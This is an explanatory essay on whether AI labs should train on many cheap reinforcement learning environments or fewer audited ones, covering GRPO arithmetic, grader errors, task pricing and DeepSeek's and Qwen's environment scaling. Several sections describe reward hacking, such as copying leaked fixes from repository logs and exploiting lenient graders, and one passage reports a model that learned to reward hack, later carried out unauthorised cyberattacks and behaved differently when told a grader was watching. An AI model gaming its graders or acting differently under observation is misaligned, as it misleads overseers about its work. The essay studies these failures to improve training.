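# Many cheap reinforcement learning environments or fewer audited ones

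## Environments, graders and the two sides of the dispute

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and making the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They apply it mainly to work that a computer can score, such as mathematics, programming, and using websites and office software. An environment is the setting in which the model acts during training. It consists of the model's tools, its files or simulated application, and the rules for how these respond. A task is one instruction in an environment together with a grader, which is the program, test suite or second model that scores the attempt.

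AI labs build some environments themselves and buy others. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* puts American companies' data sales to Chinese labs, including environments, at roughly half a billion dollars. Buyers can spend such sums on a very large number of environments that a script or a language model generates with little checking, or on far fewer audited ones, which people or programs have checked for flaws, repairing or removing what fails. Builders disagree about which option improves a model more and which is more likely to teach it to cheat.

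### One coding task from prompt to weight update

Many coding tasks begin with a repository, the folder that holds a project's source code and the record of every change to it. ChinaTalk reports that vendors buy repositories from companies because they contain real bugs alongside the engineers' fixes. The builder restores the code to how it was just before a fix and packs it into a container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a small computer. The model receives a prompt to repair the bug. The grader is a set of tests. Some fail on the buggy code and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should keep passing.

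In one complete attempt, called a rollout, the model reads the prompt, opens files, runs commands and edits code until it stops or uses up its allowance. The harness, the shared code that runs attempts and reports scores, then runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The trainer repeats this several times from the same starting point, and the attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the trainer collects eight rollouts and two pass.

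How those eight scores change the model depends on the algorithm. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the average of its own group. Every rollout receives an "advantage":

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

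Here r is the rollout's reward. If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. The trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the words of passing rollouts more probable and those of failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to these numbers and with a cap on the size of the change, then moves to the next batch. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a batch holds 512 prompts with 16 attempts each, or more than 8,000 rollouts.

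Every word in a rollout receives the same advantage, including the words of a mistake that the model later corrected. The advantage also doesn't depend on how the rollout passed. If one of the two passing attempts fixed the bug and the other passed only because the test was weak, both get +1.73.

If all eight rollouts pass, the mean is 1, and every numerator and the standard deviation are 0. The formula is then undefined, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The same happens when all eight fail. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the general rule for pass-or-fail rewards. If k of G rollouts pass, the update points from the average failing rollout toward the average passing one, and its strength is multiplied by √(k(G − k)) / G. That factor is 0.433 for two passes in eight, reaches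 its maximum of 0.5 at four, and falls to zero when none or all pass.

Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups are unanimous when the trainer draws eight attempts per problem from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. *DAPO* discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this step, the last of several changes to the training recipe, raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The discarded rollouts still use compute, so training on a set of tasks that are mostly too easy or mostly broken uses a lot of compute even if the tasks cost nothing to make.

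### Rollouts, tasks and environments

People in the field use "environment scaling" to mean several things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates them most clearly. It defines an environment as an executable set of rules that determine what states exist, what actions the model can take, how those actions change the state, what the model observes, and what feedback it receives. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting condition and a check for success.

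Sampling sixteen attempts at the same bug instead of eight is then trajectory scaling (a trajectory is a rollout). Adding more bugs that the model fixes with the same tools is task scaling. Environment scaling requires different rules, such as those of a simulated holiday-rental site where the model clicks through listings and filters. Two programs with different code count as one environment if they respond identically to everything the model tries. If a generator builds websites where only the paths needed for its own tasks work, on this view it produces new tasks rather than new environments, because nobody could reuse the sites as standalone environments.

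Published counts rarely follow these distinctions. According to Barber and Denain, a simulated office application may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly has just one. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats the number of environments as a dimension of scaling, alongside model size and the volume of rollouts, and its examples range from 191 tool-use sandboxes to more than 45,000 coding containers. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, much of the larger figure looks like task scaling, because the command line and test feedback probably work much the same way across repositories. The distinction matters because evidence that more tasks help only weakly supports the claim that more kinds of environment help, and vice versa.

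### What makes an environment good

"Quality" also covers several properties, and an environment can have some without the others. The people Barber and Denain interviewed put a sound grader first, meaning that a model gets a high reward only if it really did the task. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) also ranks correctness as the most basic requirement and lists the usual checks. Builders run the environment and drop whatever crashes, replay a known good solution and compare the final state, or ask experts to review it. Replaying a good solution shows that a correct attempt can pass, but it doesn't test whether a wrong attempt can pass too. Testing that takes more work, because somebody has to look for wrong attempts that pass.

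A task must also be possible to complete. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found a workable sequence of steps to the goal for only 48.6% of tasks in web environments newly generated by a language model. A model being trained on the other tasks would fail them however well it acted.

How hard a task is depends on the model being trained. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The lower bound depends on group size, as the formula for unanimous groups shows. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail about two times in three. With 64 attempts per question, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, they all fail about 4% of the time. A task with a pass rate of zero may be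 hard or impossible, and builders can tell which only if someone solves it without having seen the answer.

Environments also differ in realism, the degree to which they resemble the work that the model will eventually do. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many hastily generated, buggy copies of websites on offer. But a grader can be sound even if the environment is neither realistic nor expensive. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents in fictional worlds that a program builds from rules alone, with no human or language model involved. Each extra task costs practically nothing, and the grader is exact because the program that made the world can also derive the answer. Such worlds lack the linguistic richness of material that people have curated. A task may therefore be cheap because a program can derive its answer or because nobody checked it, and the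 objections to cheap environments apply much more strongly to unchecked ones.

### How graders err

The true reward is the score the designer intended, and the proxy reward is the score the grader gives. They can differ in two ways. A false positive is a wrong attempt that earns the reward. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repository bugs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that passed the tests. A false negative is a right attempt that earns nothing, as when the answer key has "1/2", the model writes "0.5", and the grader compares the characters. Four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. What counts as an error depends on what the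 designer intended. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct number reached through a faulty argument is a false positive.

Gupta and Joshi also separate errors by their structure, and much of the dispute depends on this distinction. An error is random if its probability does not depend on what the model wrote, beyond whether the attempt is right. Occasional test failures caused by a slow machine are close to random. An error is systematic if it follows some property of the task or the attempt, like the rejection of every decimal. A systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger is an exploitable flaw. For instance, some language models used as graders have approved a response consisting of a single colon. A task with at least one exploitable flaw is gameable.

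Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward without doing the task as intended. In the bug-fixing task, the repository's history may still contain the engineers' later fix. A model that finds and copies this fix will pass every test without diagnosing the bug. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, claim that two thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo-V2.6 models leaked solutions through their repository logs. Their short forum post, which seeks support for an auditing team, does not explain how they arrived at the figure.

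The advantage formula shows which flaws affect training most. A grader that passes everything produces unanimous groups, which waste compute but don't push the model in any direction. If a task is impossible but has an exploitable flaw, and one rollout in eight happens to find the exploit, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven honest failures get −0.38 each. Per rollout, the push toward the exploit is stronger than the push toward honest success in the earlier example with two passes.

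### The case for variety and the case for checking

Those who favour many environments point out that a model trained under one set of rules may fail when the tools, page layout or feedback changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that more training under the same rules cannot fix this, because it never rewards working out new ones. Training across many sets of rules does reward this, since no fixed routine succeeds in all of them. On this view, imperfect graders are acceptable. If grading errors are independent of what the model does, they push it in no consistent direction and average out over thousands of tasks, while real skill is rewarded in nearly all of them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. Variety should also reduce the effect of systematic errors, because a trick that fools one grader will often fail with the next. And when a program or a model can write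 environments at almost no cost, it seems wasteful to make only as many as people have time to inspect.

One argument for fewer, audited environments is financial. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out that on a fixed budget, buying more tasks means less care goes into each one, and the lab then runs very expensive computation on whatever it bought. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, and they expected labs to end up paying a few thousand dollars per task. A second argument is that training reinforces the grader errors a model finds and can exploit. Once a rollout exploits a flaw, the update makes that behaviour more frequent, so later groups contain more of it and further updates strengthen it again. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. More tasks from the same generator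 may therefore only give the model more practice at exploiting the same flaw.

The two sides disagree less about the value of variety than their slogans suggest. Erdil and colleagues count reduced diversity among the costs of generating tasks by program, so they would deny that more environments bring more variety. Zhang and colleagues grant that expert curation is often the fastest way to a good testbed, and that a model that will be used in one stable setting may need only more tasks within that setting. The remaining dispute is largely empirical. The two sides disagree about whether cheaply produced environments really differ and whether their errors are independent or shared.

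The answer may also differ for capability and for safety. A model trained on mostly sound tasks can get better at programming while learning from the flawed ones that fooling the grader earns reward. Qi, Wright and colleagues, in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, describe an extreme case from Anthropic, a model named Hacker-Opus that learned to reward hack and later carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The checkpoint they started from never did so. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentator's account of the experiment, the researchers deliberately picked the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved like the ordinary model elsewhere, unless the prompt said that a grader was watching. Because the environments were so bad, the experiment cannot show what a few gameable tasks among many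 sound ones would do, but it does give developers a reason to care about flaws that never lower a benchmark score. Qi and colleagues warn that reward hacking is very hard to remove once reinforcement learning runs at large scale. They want labs to put much more effort into attacking their own environments to find flaws and into monitoring training transcripts.

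## Mechanize's argument for spending thousands of dollars per task

In their August 2025 essay, Erdil and colleagues use the cost of training on a task to estimate what a lab should pay for it. They concluded that labs were already inefficient if they spent much less than about $500 per task, and that this figure would rise roughly fivefold within a year. Mechanize has a stake in the answer because it sells environments, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs building them. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, so the stake matters mostly for the steps that Erdil and colleagues assert without deriving.

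### The $2,400 estimate

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies charge outside developers by the token. Erdil and colleagues took the price of xAI's model Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens, as the cost of compute. An average attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task ran to about 20,000 tokens, but they were already seeing about 100,000 on frontier training tasks. Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year, which gave 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 rollouts per task:

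500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per run

Labs use the same task in several research and production runs. Assuming five uses, the lifetime compute cost is $2,400.

The essay doesn't explain its $500 figure for 2025, but the same formula with 100,000 tokens gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. Both recommended prices therefore roughly equal what the lab will spend on compute for the task.

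Because the estimate is a product of four numbers, halving any of them halves the result.

| Assumptions | Lifetime compute per task |
|---|---|
| As in the essay | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $480 |
| 2 million tokens per rollout | $9,600 |
| 16 rollouts per run | $600 |
| One run instead of five | $480 |
| $5 per million tokens | $800 |
| 100,000 tokens, 16 rollouts and $5 per million | $40 |

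The group size of 64 is doubtful. Erdil and colleagues attribute it to the training of DeepSeek-R1, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report 16 outputs per question in *DeepSeek-R1*. The figure of 64 appears in the earlier *DeepSeekMath*. Guo, Yang and colleagues also capped outputs at 32,768 tokens in the first stage of training. At $15 per million tokens, a group of 16 outputs at that cap costs about $7.90, barely more than a single rollout in the essay's projection. There is no standard group size, though. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give a range from a few rollouts per question to hundreds.

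How often a lab can reuse a task depends on how quickly its models learn to solve it reliably. Copies of websites seem to last, since *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes them as one-time purchases that labs keep for future models. A task built on a single bug may not last, because a stronger model will fix the bug in every rollout and learn nothing from it.

The right price for compute is harder to settle. Erdil and colleagues use the price charged to customers, because compute spent on training could have served those customers instead. That price is right for a lab that turns customers away because it lacks hardware. If the lab has spare capacity, or would have to cut prices to sell more, the compute is worth less to it. On the other hand, the formula includes only the cost of rollouts, not the cost of updating the model's weights. ChinaTalk cites a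 study in which rollouts took more than 70% of training time, so the rest of training would add at most about 43% to the rollout cost if cost is proportional to time.

### From complements to equal spending

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, and that a lab that spends far too little on one wastes most of what it spends on the other. They infer that spending per task on data and on compute will rise in proportion. They add that paying only $100 for a task would make little sense when a lab spends $2,400 on compute for it.

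A standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, shows how far this reasoning goes. Let D be a lab's spending on data, C its spending on compute, and Y the performance it gets:

Y = D^a × C^(1 − a)

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much data matters. If either D or C is zero, so is Y. An extra dollar of data raises Y by aY/D, and an extra dollar of compute raises it by (1 − a)Y/C. The lab gets the most from its budget when these two gains are equal, which happens when

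D / C = a / (1 − a)

The ratio of data spending to compute spending doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so the two grow in proportion, as the essay predicts. But the formula doesn't require the ratio to be 1. A lab that spends $2,400 on compute should spend $2,400 on data if a is 1/2, but only $240 if a is 1/11. Erdil and colleagues never derive a, and instead use figures that put it at about one half.

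The share also determines how much performance a lab loses by using the $100 task. If a is 1/2, a lab that spends $100 on data and $2,400 on compute gets 39% of the performance it would get by splitting the same $2,500 evenly. If a is 1/11, it gets more than 97% of the best performance possible for $2,500. The essay compares the $100 task to cheap tires on a Ferrari, which fits the smaller share better, since even excellent tires cost a small fraction of the car's price.

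Constant budget shares for data and compute are an assumption. If the two are harder to substitute for each other than Cobb–Douglas assumes, data's share of the budget shrinks when tasks become cheaper to make, perhaps because language models write them.

The formula also treats data as a single quantity, so it can't show whether to buy many tasks or few. The essay's simpler observation that each task adds its own compute costs is more useful for that decision. If a task costs $100 and its compute $2,400, doubling the price of the task raises the total by only 4%. A lab with a fixed total budget would have to give up about one task in 26 to double its spending on each of the others, which is probably a good trade. If each task already costs $2,400, however, doubling the price would mean giving up a third of the tasks.

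Wasted compute alone justifies less spending per task than the essay's title suggests. Suppose that a $2,400 task always works, that some $100 tasks teach the model nothing, and that training on either kind takes $2,400 of compute. The total is then $4,800 for an expensive task and $2,500 for a cheap one, so the expensive tasks are the better buy only if more than about 48% of the cheap ones are useless. Unchecked generation can produce that many useless tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, just over half of the web tasks had no workable solution. But if a lab drops a task when all 64 attempts in the first run fail, it loses $580 on that task instead of $2,500, and the cheap tasks remain the better buy until about 80% of them are useless.

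Dropping tasks that no model passes does not remove gameable ones, which produce a normal-looking mix of passes and failures. The case for paying thousands of dollars per task therefore depends mainly on how much more a model learns from a carefully made task and how much harm a gameable one does, neither of which Erdil and colleagues measured.

### The exchange between jsd and Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, independently reached a similar rule. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Greenblatt, 2025), he mainly argued that better environments would not push AI progress above its existing trend, but he also suggested that a lab could reasonably spend within the same order of magnitude on an environment as on the compute to train on it. He estimated that this compute would cost $10 to $1,000 for a hard software engineering task,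 based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each.

A commenter called jsd agreed and pointed Greenblatt to the Mechanize essay, which he hadn't known of. Greenblatt replied that he agreed with its direction but thought it overstated what labs would be spending on the average environment within a year, perhaps by ten times or more. jsd then traced the difference to the cost of one attempt, which was $7.50 in the essay and 10 cents to $1 in Greenblatt's estimate. The number of attempts didn't explain it, because the essay's 64 rollouts in each of five runs make 320, which is within Greenblatt's range. jsd added that 500,000 tokens is not especially long for hard software tasks, which often run into the millions.

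Greenblatt expected a lower average because companies also train on many smaller tasks, and because models may not use many tokens in most environments. He also thought the markup in customer prices could easily account for a factor of three. At a third of the Grok 4 price, his range of 10 cents to $1 buys between 20,000 and 200,000 tokens. The low end is the length of a SWE-bench Verified attempt, and the high end is twice what Mechanize was seeing at the frontier in 2025. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks are typical, and Greenblatt granted that the gap narrows considerably for the hardest software engineering tasks. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought his range was too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

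He had another objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the cost of compute. He expected spending on environments to stay at about a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute, because companies have an industrial process for buying more compute but no comparable way to buy many more good environments quickly. Barber and Denain's interviews support this. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the main bottleneck, and said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

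This claim is about what labs can buy rather than what they would ideally spend. In the formula above, a lab that can't get enough good data would gain more from spending another dollar on it than on compute. Total spending could then stay low even while good environments sold for high prices. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a blog post for data vendors, describes such a market, in which labs are generally shorter of data than of compute, though its author offers to work with those vendors. Greenblatt thought it more plausible that companies would pay Mechanize's prices for some high-quality environments than that the typical environment would be very expensive.

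There isn't yet enough public spending data to test the factor of ten. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The two sums come from different companies, and the larger one covers much besides reinforcement learning. If a twentieth of it went to reinforcement learning, $1 billion of environments would cost about as much as the reinforcement learning compute. If half did, the environments would cost about a tenth as much as that compute.

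Greenblatt also worked out what $1 billion would buy: 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He called the returns to quality unclear. If training compute costs $2,400 per environment, as Mechanize estimated, training on 100,000 environments would add $240 million to the purchase price, while training on 10 million would add $24 billion, several times the roughly $6 billion Greenblatt guessed Anthropic might spend in total in 2025. If compute costs $100 per environment, near the middle of Greenblatt's own range, training on 10 million would add $1 billion.

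### What labs were paying in 2026

Erdil and colleagues forecast that within about a year, by roughly August 2026, labs would spend a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models. Barber and Denain conducted their interviews about halfway through that period, in early 2026. Several people gave them a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder said that $20,000 was possible but rare. The geometric midpoint of the range is about $630, which is close to what Erdil and colleagues considered efficient in 2025 and well below their forecast. It is also above $240, the $2,400 estimate divided by Greenblatt's ten, though he was talking about all environments, including those that labs generate for themselves. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's $2,400 estimate for perspective but did not check it.

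Software replicas are priced separately and cost much more, but buyers can spread that cost over many tasks. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. If each replica supports 200 tasks, the website adds $100 to the cost of a task and the Slack replica adds $1,500. *Don't build an RL environment startup* puts clones of the business applications Linear and Salesforce at hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions, and *The data industry is still immature* relays a second-hand claim that Anthropic and OpenAI pay over $1 million for individual environments.

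Price is also a poor measure of how carefully a task was checked. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times more to be the only customer. A task that normally sells for $500 would then cost $2,000 to $2,500 with no extra checking. Conversely, a vendor that sells the same task to five labs at $500 each can spend up to $2,500 on making and checking it. ChinaTalk reports that reselling costs vendors practically nothing and that products lose value as models improve, which gives vendors a reason to sell widely and soon.

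The forecast of a few thousand dollars per task is unconfirmed, because reports from later in 2026 mostly give totals, which don't show what a typical task cost. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, from November, traces the half-billion-dollar figure for Chinese labs' purchases to Forbes and says it covers data labelling broadly, with no separate amount for environments. Lawfare puts labs' spending on environments at billions of dollars a year.

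Some factors push prices down. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make their products interchangeable and cheaper. ChinaTalk adds that a developer who waits long enough might as well have a strong model such as GPT-6 Astra build the environment.

Erdil and colleagues also expected labs to move away from tasks that programs generate, but the evidence is against them. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected labs to be building coding tasks with automated pipelines. These pipelines collect past bug fixes from public repositories and use a language model to work out how to install and test each project. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $2,400 apiece, that many tasks would have cost about $59 million.

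## Developers that scaled up the number of environments, 2025–2026

Much of the interest in generating environments comes from the view that a shortage of them now limits AI progress. According to Barber and Denain, the researcher Kevin Lu has argued that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces a post in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expressed a similar view by comparing what successive training methods needed. In his account, pretraining needed a large, diverse and high-quality collection of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, needed conversations written by contract workers. Reinforcement learning needs environments because they let a model act and see what happens.

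GRPO doesn't update a model when all its sampled answers to a problem get the same reward, so a lab that adds compute without adding tasks will increasingly waste it on problems its model always solves. Barber and Denain likewise warn that additional compute may be wasted without diverse, high-quality environments.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that the labs are currently betting on training with millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of diverse environments. They hope this will produce general problem-solving skill, such as the ability to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. But even if progress can't continue without new environments, acquiring many of them may not make it faster.

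### Greenblatt's reply to the prediction of a jump

In a September 2025 post that doesn't mention Lu, Greenblatt responds to people who did expect AI progress to speed up. They told him that companies had scaled up compute for reinforcement learning but used very poor environments, because good ones were hard to find quickly. Once companies had good ones, they said, capabilities would rise well above the existing trend.

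Greenblatt replied that the trend already includes this kind of improvement. He thought better environments had driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and he expected the same for the next year or two. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks enormous to the people working on it, and that a promising new advance is usually needed to keep the trend from slowing. He counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend. One was deep learning at scale, starting with the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, and the other, less certainly, was the scaling up of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1.

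One objection to Greenblatt's argument is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so past progress couldn't reflect the gains from them. Greenblatt answered that the people and money now going into environments would come from other projects that were nearly as useful. This is the weakest point in his argument, or at least the one that depends most on facts outsiders can't see. If environments are a far better use of resources than the projects they displace, progress should speed up. He acknowledged this possibility but called it a specific hypothesis that public evidence didn't support well.

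He also estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective compute equals only about half a year of progress. He was discussing badly executed training runs, but the same conversion applies to environments. If better environments quadrupled a lab's effective compute, the lab would get a one-time gain of about six months.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, expected that companies would not do reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks well until 2026 or 2027, based on how long they had taken to copy earlier advances. Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's chatbots, and Google took more than two years. If he is right, much of the benefit of better environments was still to come when Greenblatt wrote, though it could arrive gradually, without changing the trend.

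### How DeepSeek generated its environments

Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the most detailed account of environment scaling by a major developer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on its model of that name, describes over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 prompts. These figures suggest an average of about 47 tasks per environment, but the ratio differs considerably between kinds of environment.

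| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Prompts | Main automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Generated | An agent confirms the recorded answer and rejects all rival answers |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real repositories | Extracted from GitHub | The engineers' fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real programming notebooks | Extracted from existing problems | None described |
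| General | 4,417 | Generated | Generated | The reference solution passes, and the model passes at least once in 100 attempts |

All 1,827 of DeepSeek's generated environments belong to the general category, which contains about 5% of the tasks, or 2.4 per environment. The other 95% run on real tools. If environments differ only when their rules do, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the 50,000 search tasks nearly count as one environment. DeepSeek therefore scaled up tasks in a few familiar settings and added a small but much more varied set of generated environments.

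An agent built each of those worlds, starting from a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collected or invented relevant data, stored them in a database and wrote tools for the task, each a small function such as one that lists all hotels in a city. Next it proposed a simple task and wrote one program to solve it and another to grade solutions. The solving program could use only the tools and ordinary logic and could not read the database directly, so a passing solution showed that the tools were sufficient. If the solution failed, the agent revised one program or the other until the solution passed. The agent then made the task harder, updated both programs and added tools where necessary.

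One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's budget rules depend on the hotel price. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must total less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search through combinations, but a short program can check a finished plan, so a model can write tasks that it usually fails. On a random sample of 50 tasks, the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek says it used for synthesis, passed 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5 did best with 62%.

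The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had had the same 12% chance of passing each task, it would have passed about 40% of them at least once in four attempts. It actually passed 26%, so some tasks were fairly easy for the model and many others were nearly impossible.

### What DeepSeek's checks could catch

DeepSeek finished by running reinforcement learning on the generated tasks and keeping only those that the model passed at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes most tasks that are impossible or far too hard, but it keeps an impossible task if the model passes even once by exploiting a flaw in it.

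A filter that removes tasks the model never passes can raise the share of gameable tasks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate tasks are gameable, and the model passes all of those at least once but never passes half of the other 900. The filter then keeps 100 gameable tasks and 450 sound ones, and the gameable share rises from 10% to 18%. The share will rise whenever gameable tasks are easier to pass than sound ones.

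The earlier step, in which the agent revised its two programs until they agreed, has a similar limitation. It catches a grader that rejects the reference solution, but if the agent misunderstood its own task, both programs may contain the same mistake. An agent that can edit the grader can also get the programs to agree by making the grader more lenient.

The search tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* went through a stricter process. One agent explored an obscure subject with search tools and wrote a question and answer. Several other agents, with different model versions and instructions, then tried to answer it. A checking agent with its own search tools examined every answer several times, and DeepSeek kept the question only if the recorded answer was right and all the others were demonstrably wrong. This selects for difficult questions and removes many ambiguous ones, since a rival answer that might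 also be correct disqualifies the question. However, all the agents relied on DeepSeek's own models, so an error those models share could pass every check. DeepSeek also added some search tasks that had no single right answer, and a second model scored the responses against written criteria.

For coding, DeepSeek began with millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes from GitHub. It used simple rules and a language model to discard pairs with unclear descriptions or no usable tests, and an agent then tried to install each remaining project and run its tests. The final set had 24,667 tasks, at most about 1.2% of the starting pairs if "millions" means at least two million. The last check was to apply the engineers' original fix, which can't detect tests that also accept wrong fixes.

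DeepSeek gives no error rate for any of its graders. It also doesn't say how many tasks its agent generated before the 100-attempt filter, so outsiders can't tell how often the agent produced unusable ones.

### What the ablation compared

To measure what the generated general tasks contributed, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and trained it only on those tasks. It turned off the model's extended reasoning so that practice at long reasoning couldn't account for the result. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and coding environments, did no better on these benchmarks than the starting model.

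Search and coding tasks made up most of DeepSeek's collection, but training on them did not help the model call unfamiliar tools, while training on a few thousand generated tasks did. DeepSeek says its reinforcement learning never included the environments or tools in the benchmarks used to test this, which makes it less likely that the model improved by practising on the benchmarks themselves. Similarly, a founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but the skills don't carry over as well.

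The comparison doesn't show that the number of environments mattered. DeepSeek did not test whether training on all 1,827 generated environments works better than training on 200 of them, or whether 4,417 tasks spread over 1,827 environments work better than the same number of tasks in ten. The generated tasks also resemble the benchmarks more closely than search and coding do, since both the generated tasks and the benchmarks require a model to call unfamiliar functions in the right order, so a few well-chosen environments might have produced most of the gain. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also came from a separate training run, and there is no sign that DeepSeek matched the amount of compute.

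The finished model's scores are even harder to interpret because they reflect several choices at once. DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the cost of pretraining on the stages that followed, and reports that performance kept improving as it gave reinforcement learning more compute. It also trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and search, and used their outputs to train the final one.

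### Larger numbers from Qwen and others

Alibaba's Qwen team made a stronger claim in *Qwen3.5*, its February 2026 announcement of a model family. The team attributed most of the improvement from post-training, the training that follows pretraining, to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It said it concentrated on making environments harder and more general instead of targeting particular benchmarks.

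A chart in the announcement shows general agent ability rising as the team scaled up environments. The team measured ability by Qwen's average rank among the compared models on five benchmarks. Rank depends on which models are compared, and it doesn't show the size of a gain. A one-point gain can move a model up several places when scores are close, while a ten-point gain may not move it at all if the next model is far ahead. The team doesn't say how many environments it used or whether it held compute fixed, and it doesn't report on grader errors. It promised further scaling results in a later technical report.

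On the page for a smaller model in the family, Qwen describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments". The main announcement uses the figure to describe the training software, which it says can accommodate environments and agent harnesses on the scale of millions. The figure does not necessarily count different environments, since a system could reach it by running many copies of the same few at once. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, such copies add rollouts but no new environments.

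*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's search-agent team, describes a fully automatic pipeline that generates data for every stage of training without costly human annotation. The model has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. The team claims state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks of online research. If so, a developer can build a strong research agent without paying people to label its data. But the benchmark results are for the whole training method and don't isolate the effect of having more environments.

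The American company Prime Intellect has tried to increase variety by drawing on many builders. In *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) presents its Environments Hub and its Verifiers software library. He treats an environment as a reusable package of tasks, a harness and rewards that developers can use for reinforcement learning, testing and producing fine-tuning data. The company also offers bounties for environments, which according to Barber and Denain cover existing benchmarks, tool servers, AI research problems and textbook questions. That range probably brings more real variety than thousands of worlds from a single generator, since different people wrote the rules. But quality may vary with the builder, and a benchmark that a model has trained on is no longer a fair test of it.

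Not everyone aims for many kinds of environment. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills and resemble each other, so that a model can build on what it has learned.

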